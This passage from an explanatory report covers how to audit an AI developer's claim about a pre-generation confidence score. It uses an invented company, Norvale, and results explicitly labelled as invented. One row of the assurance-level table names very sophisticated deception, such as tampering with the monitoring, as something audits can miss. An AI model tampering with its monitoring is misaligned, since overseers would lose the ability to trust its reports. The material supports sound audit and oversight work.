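These results are weaker for the closed model, the kind that matters to most buyers. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, drawing ten answers and measuring their agreement scored 0.696, slightly better than the follow-up method's 0.678. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

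More importantly, nearly all of the follow-up method's information comes after the answer. A buyer can use it to choose which answers to check, but not to send a hard question to a stronger model before the first model answers it. Asking the five tested models for their confidence beforehand gave an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.63 on the two sets of open questions. The study therefore doesn't show that a black-box method can replace a pre-generation score.

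If the interface returns only answers, a buyer can still build their own score from follow-up questions. If it doesn't report token probabilities, the buyer can estimate them by asking each follow-up question repeatedly, which lowered AUROC by less than 0.02 in one test. The buyer's score would provide a baseline for Norvale's score but would not test it. If the buyer's score reached an AUROC of 0.85 and Norvale's displayed score reached 0.82, the only reason to pay for Norvale's would be that it arrives earlier and needs no extra queries.

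The buyer's argument is weakest when the model changes, because a separate classifier can go on predicting the old model's mistakes after a new release. A buyer who doesn't know how the service computes the score can't foresee this failure and has to keep grading samples of answers to notice it. Sam and colleagues used replies to follow-up questions to distinguish GPT-4o mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998, so a buyer could also use such replies to detect a change of model.

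Black-box testing can be enough for a buyer, provided it continues for as long as the buyer relies on the score. The buyer could drop the word "internal" from the contract and have Norvale promise an AUROC and a calibration error on the buyer's own questions. A regulator checking Norvale's advertising can't disregard that word, because Norvale advertises where the score comes from.

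## Writing the verdict and keeping it current

An audit with enough access produces a separate result for each part of the claim, and the results may disagree. The table shows invented results for Norvale-2, release 2.4. The auditor sent 4,800 newly written questions in the agreed mix, and the model answered half of them correctly. The written terms require three strata to meet the calibration tolerance separately: questions that ask for a date, questions that ask for a name, and all others.

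| Part | Invented result, with interval | Promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AUROC of 0.83 (0.818 to 0.842) | At least 0.80 | Pass |
| Calibration, all questions | Error of 0.02 (0.00 to 0.03) | At most 0.05 | Pass |
| Calibration, dates | Scores too high by 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | At most 0.05 | Fail |
| Earliness | All 4,800 scores match commitments that Norvale sent before it received the seeds | No mismatch | Supported |
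| Internal origin | Lead of 0.055 over the question-only predictor (0.044 to 0.066) | At least 0.05 | Inconclusive |
| Identity | Replay matches on 200 random requests from ordinary accounts | No mismatch | Supported |
| Scope | Names and other answers pass, dates fail | Every required stratum passes | Fail |

The model answered 432 of the 960 date questions correctly, or 45%, while its average score on them was 0.55. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average score and accuracy, so a gap clearly above 0.05 is enough to fail the stratum. The gap's confidence interval is wider than a 95% interval because the auditor tested three strata. Dates make up only a fifth of the questions, so an error of 0.10 on them adds 0.02 to the overall figure.

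The commitments alone would not rule out a private draft, but the replay also showed that the agreed probe gives the displayed scores when applied to activations from the end of prefill. The replay leaves a small gap in the evidence that the same model handled every request. If Norvale sent 1.5% of requests to another model, a random sample of 200 would still show no mismatches about 5% of the time.

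### The opinion these results justify

> The auditor does not confirm Norvale's claim as published. On short factual questions in English, the pre-generation score of Norvale-2, release 2.4, ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as Norvale promised, and its average calibration error is within the promised limit. On questions that ask for a date, the score overstates the chance of a right answer by about 10 percentage points, which is outside the limit. The evidence supports Norvale's statements that the score comes before the answer and from the release customers use. The score beats the agreed question-only predictor, but the test was inconclusive on whether it does so by the promised margin. This opinion applies to the settings in the annex, on the date of issue.

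It would go too far to write "Independent audit confirms that Norvale-2 knows when it will be wrong," though Norvale's marketing department might prefer it. That wording leaves out the dates, counts an inconclusive result as a pass, and suggests much better foresight than an AUROC of 0.83, at which a wrong answer ranks above a right one in confidence in about one pair in six.

A critic could overstate the results in the other direction by writing, "Audit finds that Norvale's score only guesses how hard a question looks." That treats the inconclusive result as a failure. The whole interval for the lead is above zero, so the score adds something to the information the agreed predictor extracted from the text.

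Norvale could respond by excluding dates from its claim or by correcting the scores for dates. Either change needs a test on new questions, because Norvale would have chosen it after seeing these results. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to fix some problems before an audit's results are published. If Norvale does this, the final report should give both the original result and the new one.

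### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how far to trust the auditor's conclusion. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, token probabilities, some non-public information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
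| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, interviews with staff | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

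In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, given enough investment. They call the cost estimates very uncertain. The estimates are for auditing a company's whole safety and security practice, so an audit of one score should cost less.

That also makes a confidence audit hard to place on their scale. An audit through an ordinary customer account falls below level 1, because level 1 includes some non-public information. An auditor who also receives token probabilities and internal documents about the score is roughly at level 1. The invented Norvale audit combines several levels. Copying activations from the model requires white-box access, which is level 3, and checking that customers get the tested model belongs to level 2. But the audit took a few weeks and covered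 one product, so it gives at most limited assurance about Norvale as a company. Secure hardware would add a method from level 4 but wouldn't raise that level of assurance.

A single level would therefore either understate the evidence about the score or overstate the evidence about the company. If the report gives a level, it should be for the company, and the report should describe the evidence for each part of the claim separately.

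### What ISO/IEC 17029 requires

ISO/IEC 17029 is an international standard for organisations that check other organisations' claims, such as reports of greenhouse gas emissions. ISO's catalogue entry, *Conformity assessment* (2019), lists it as reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality's *Conformity assessment* (2022) reproduces the standard's text as a draft national standard, which names artificial intelligence as a possible new area of use.

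The standard distinguishes verification, which checks whether a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which checks whether a claim about the future is plausible. An auditor can verify how Norvale's score performed on 4,800 questions, but could only validate a claim that the score will stay accurate next year.

Several of the rules on independence affect a confidence audit:

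- The organisation may not give consultancy on a claim that it verifies for the same client. Consultancy includes helping to design the product behind the claim. An auditor who chose the layer for Norvale's probe, or corrected its scores for dates, could not then verify the result. Explaining the test's requirements is allowed.
- The people who ran the test may not review it or decide the verdict.
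- Staff must declare past and present links with the client, including those of family members and employers.
- The organisation must look for threats to its impartiality, including financial ones, and remove or reduce them.

The rule on consultancy limits how much an auditor can help. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more constructive process, in which outside experts examine a system throughout its development and recommend improvements. Norvale could benefit from both an audit and this kind of review, but it should probably buy them from different organisations.

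A developer's own department or a customer can comply with ISO/IEC 17029, so compliance doesn't show that an auditor is an outsider. The verification statement must therefore disclose which kind of organisation issued it. It must also identify the claim and the period it covers, the scope, the requirements, the decision and the date.

The standard doesn't guarantee that the public will see any of this. The auditor has to keep nearly everything confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees otherwise. Norvale could commission an audit, dislike the result and say nothing, so the contract should require publication whatever the outcome.

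### What the report must disclose

The published report on Norvale's score should include:

- The access that the auditor requested and received, including who computed the activations.
- Every question that Norvale's staff refused to answer and every record they withheld, with their reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.
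- Every redaction, who asked for it, and whether it affects the verdict.
- Who paid, how much, and what other business the auditor has with Norvale. Payment must not depend on the result, though an auditor who hopes for more work still has a reason to please the client. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues want the money to come from someone other than the audited company.
- The exact release, numerical precision, standing instructions, probe and conversion to probabilities.
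- The number of questions, right answers, wrong answers and refusals in each stratum, with intervals for every measure.
- Failed, inconclusive and abandoned tests, including earlier audits of the same claim.

Earlier audits matter because a developer can commission several and publish only one that passes. If Norvale's true AUROC were exactly 0.80, a single audit would show a clear pass about 2.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one clear pass in ten independent audits would be about 22%.

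### The developer's reply, and disputes over the test set

Under ISO/IEC 17029, the auditor must tell the client in advance what it intends to publish. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. The auditor could send Norvale a draft and allow two weeks for a reply. Norvale could point out errors, ask for redactions and write a response to appear with the report. The auditor would record every change made at Norvale's request.

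If they still disagree, the report should include both views, under the standard's principle of fair presentation. Norvale can also appeal, and someone who had no part in the original decision must then decide the appeal or review and approve the outcome.

Disputes over the answer key are harder to settle fairly, because Norvale has a reason to challenge only the marks that hurt it. Suppose it disputes 40 of the 528 date answers that the auditor marked wrong, and an independent expert finds that 14 of the 40 were right. Accuracy on dates rises from 45% to 46.5%, and the gap between score and accuracy falls to 0.085. The interval for the gap now starts at 0.047, so the result for dates changes from failed to inconclusive.

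But the auditor may also have marked some wrong answers as right, and Norvale won't mention those. If there are 14 of them, correcting both kinds of mistake restores the original 45%. The expert should therefore recheck all the date answers, including those marked right, without seeing the scores or knowing which marks Norvale disputed. The report should give the results before and after the corrections.

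The commitment to the test set can't settle such a dispute, because it doesn't show that the key was right.

### What ends a verdict's validity

A statement under ISO/IEC 17029 reflects the situation only at the time of issue. Brundage and colleagues say an audit should list the conditions its conclusions depend on, and that the conclusions should lapse or lose status when those conditions change materially. They note that there is no agreement on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new audit. For a confidence score, the six parts of the claim help determine what to retest.

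| Change | What the old verdict no longer supports | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Every part | Full audit of the new release |
| New system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The measured figures | Ranking, calibration and the lead over the question-only predictor, on new questions |
| Quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) | Identity, and all the measured figures | Replay against the compressed model, then new questions |
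| Retrained probe | Every part that concerns the score | New questions, and a new check of when and where the service reads the activations |
| New conversion from score to probability | Calibration | Calibration in each required stratum |
| Different questions from users | The overall figures | New weights for the existing strata; new questions for new topics |

A new system prompt matters even if the weights stay the same, because it comes before the user's question and so changes the activations at the end of the prompt. Quantisation can do more damage, as Cactus found with its four-bit model. A new conversion is less serious, because it normally leaves AUROC unchanged.

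A shift in users' questions can make the overall verdict false even if the product doesn't change. In the invented results, the scores for questions about dates are too high by 0.10, and these make up 20% of all questions. If they rose above 50%, the overall calibration error would exceed 0.05, assuming the other scores are accurate.

Norvale should have to report such changes, but the auditor shouldn't rely on its reports. At the time of the audit, Norvale can publish a separate commitment to each of the weights, the system prompt, the probe and the conversion. A later replay can show whether the service still uses the same four.

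### Small repeat tests

The cheapest repeat test needs no answer key. Each week, the auditor sends 50 fixed prompts from ordinary accounts and compares the scores with those from the audit. If nothing has changed, they should agree apart from numerical noise. If a change alters the scores on 10% of requests, 50 random prompts have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. A mismatch doesn't show that the score has got worse, only that the auditor should test it again. (If the system prompt contains the current date, small daily differences are normal.)

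Measuring whether the score has got worse requires new questions with verified answers. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AUROC, the fall has to be at least:

> 2.8 × √(SE_new² + SE_audit²)

SE_new and SE_audit are the standard errors of AUROC in the repeat test and the original audit. The factor 2.8 is 1.96, for a 95% interval, plus 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With 400 new questions, half of them answered correctly, SE_new is about 0.024, and SE_audit is 0.006. Together they give a combined standard error of about 0.025, so the smallest fall the test reliably detects is 2.8 × 0.025, or about 0.07. If Norvale's AUROC dropped from 0.83 to 0.78, below the level it promised, this test would miss the fall almost half the time.

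The table compares four schedules. The last column applies if all scores become too high, or too low, by the same amount.

| Schedule | Questions per test | Questions per year | Detectable fall in AUROC | Detectable shift in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 100 | 5,200 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Monthly | 400 | 4,800 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Quarterly | 1,200 | 4,800 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Yearly | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

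All four schedules use about the same number of questions per year, so the auditor must choose between finding a problem quickly and finding a small one. For Norvale, a sensible combination is the weekly check with fixed prompts, 1,200 new questions every quarter, and a full audit of every new release. The quarterly test would contain only about 240 date questions, so it could confirm that a large error on dates was gone, but not that the remaining error was below 0.05.

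Frequent tests also produce false alarms. Even if the score never changes, twelve monthly tests have about a one in four chance of showing at least one apparent fall in AUROC. After a single bad result, the auditor should therefore run a larger test before withdrawing the verdict. If the larger test confirms the fall, ISO/IEC 17029 requires the auditor to inform the client and consider revising or withdrawing the statement. The auditor may also warn other people who rely on it.

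### When an accuracy claim lacks support

A developer can get into legal trouble over an accuracy claim even without an AI-specific law. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI documentation tools to hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same rate. The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate, and noted that the settlement involved no payment.

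An error rate below one in 100,000 is very hard to support. Even if graders found no such errors, they would need to check about 300,000 independent outputs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is closer to Norvale's. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate on all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing. In testing, the tool was around 53% accurate on other AI-generated text.

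The FTC gave the order final approval on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC announced that the vote was 3-0. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must also keep this evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim.

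The order binds only Workado and covers only products that detect AI-generated or AI-altered content. But the alleged fault is one of scope, similar to training a confidence score on trivia and advertising it for all questions. The order's requirement for timely evidence also suggests that an audit of release 2.4 would be weak support for advertising release 2.5. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing and would probably require information about a model's testing and training.

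### Laws that register auditors

California passed two laws on AI audits in September 2026. The journalist Richard Ramos reports that the governor's office described them as the first standards of their kind in the United States.

AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors must avoid financial or business ties that would impair their independence, and may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. They must give that company a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The state can investigate violations, remove auditors from the register and refer cases for enforcement.

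SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. Such an assessment would address Norvale's claim about how well its score works only if a state law regulated the score's accuracy or Norvale's advertising of it. Whether AB 1405 would require a registered auditor for an audit of the score depends on the legal definition of a covered AI audit. An auditor who plans repeat tests in California beyond 2028 should get legal advice on that definition before signing the contract.
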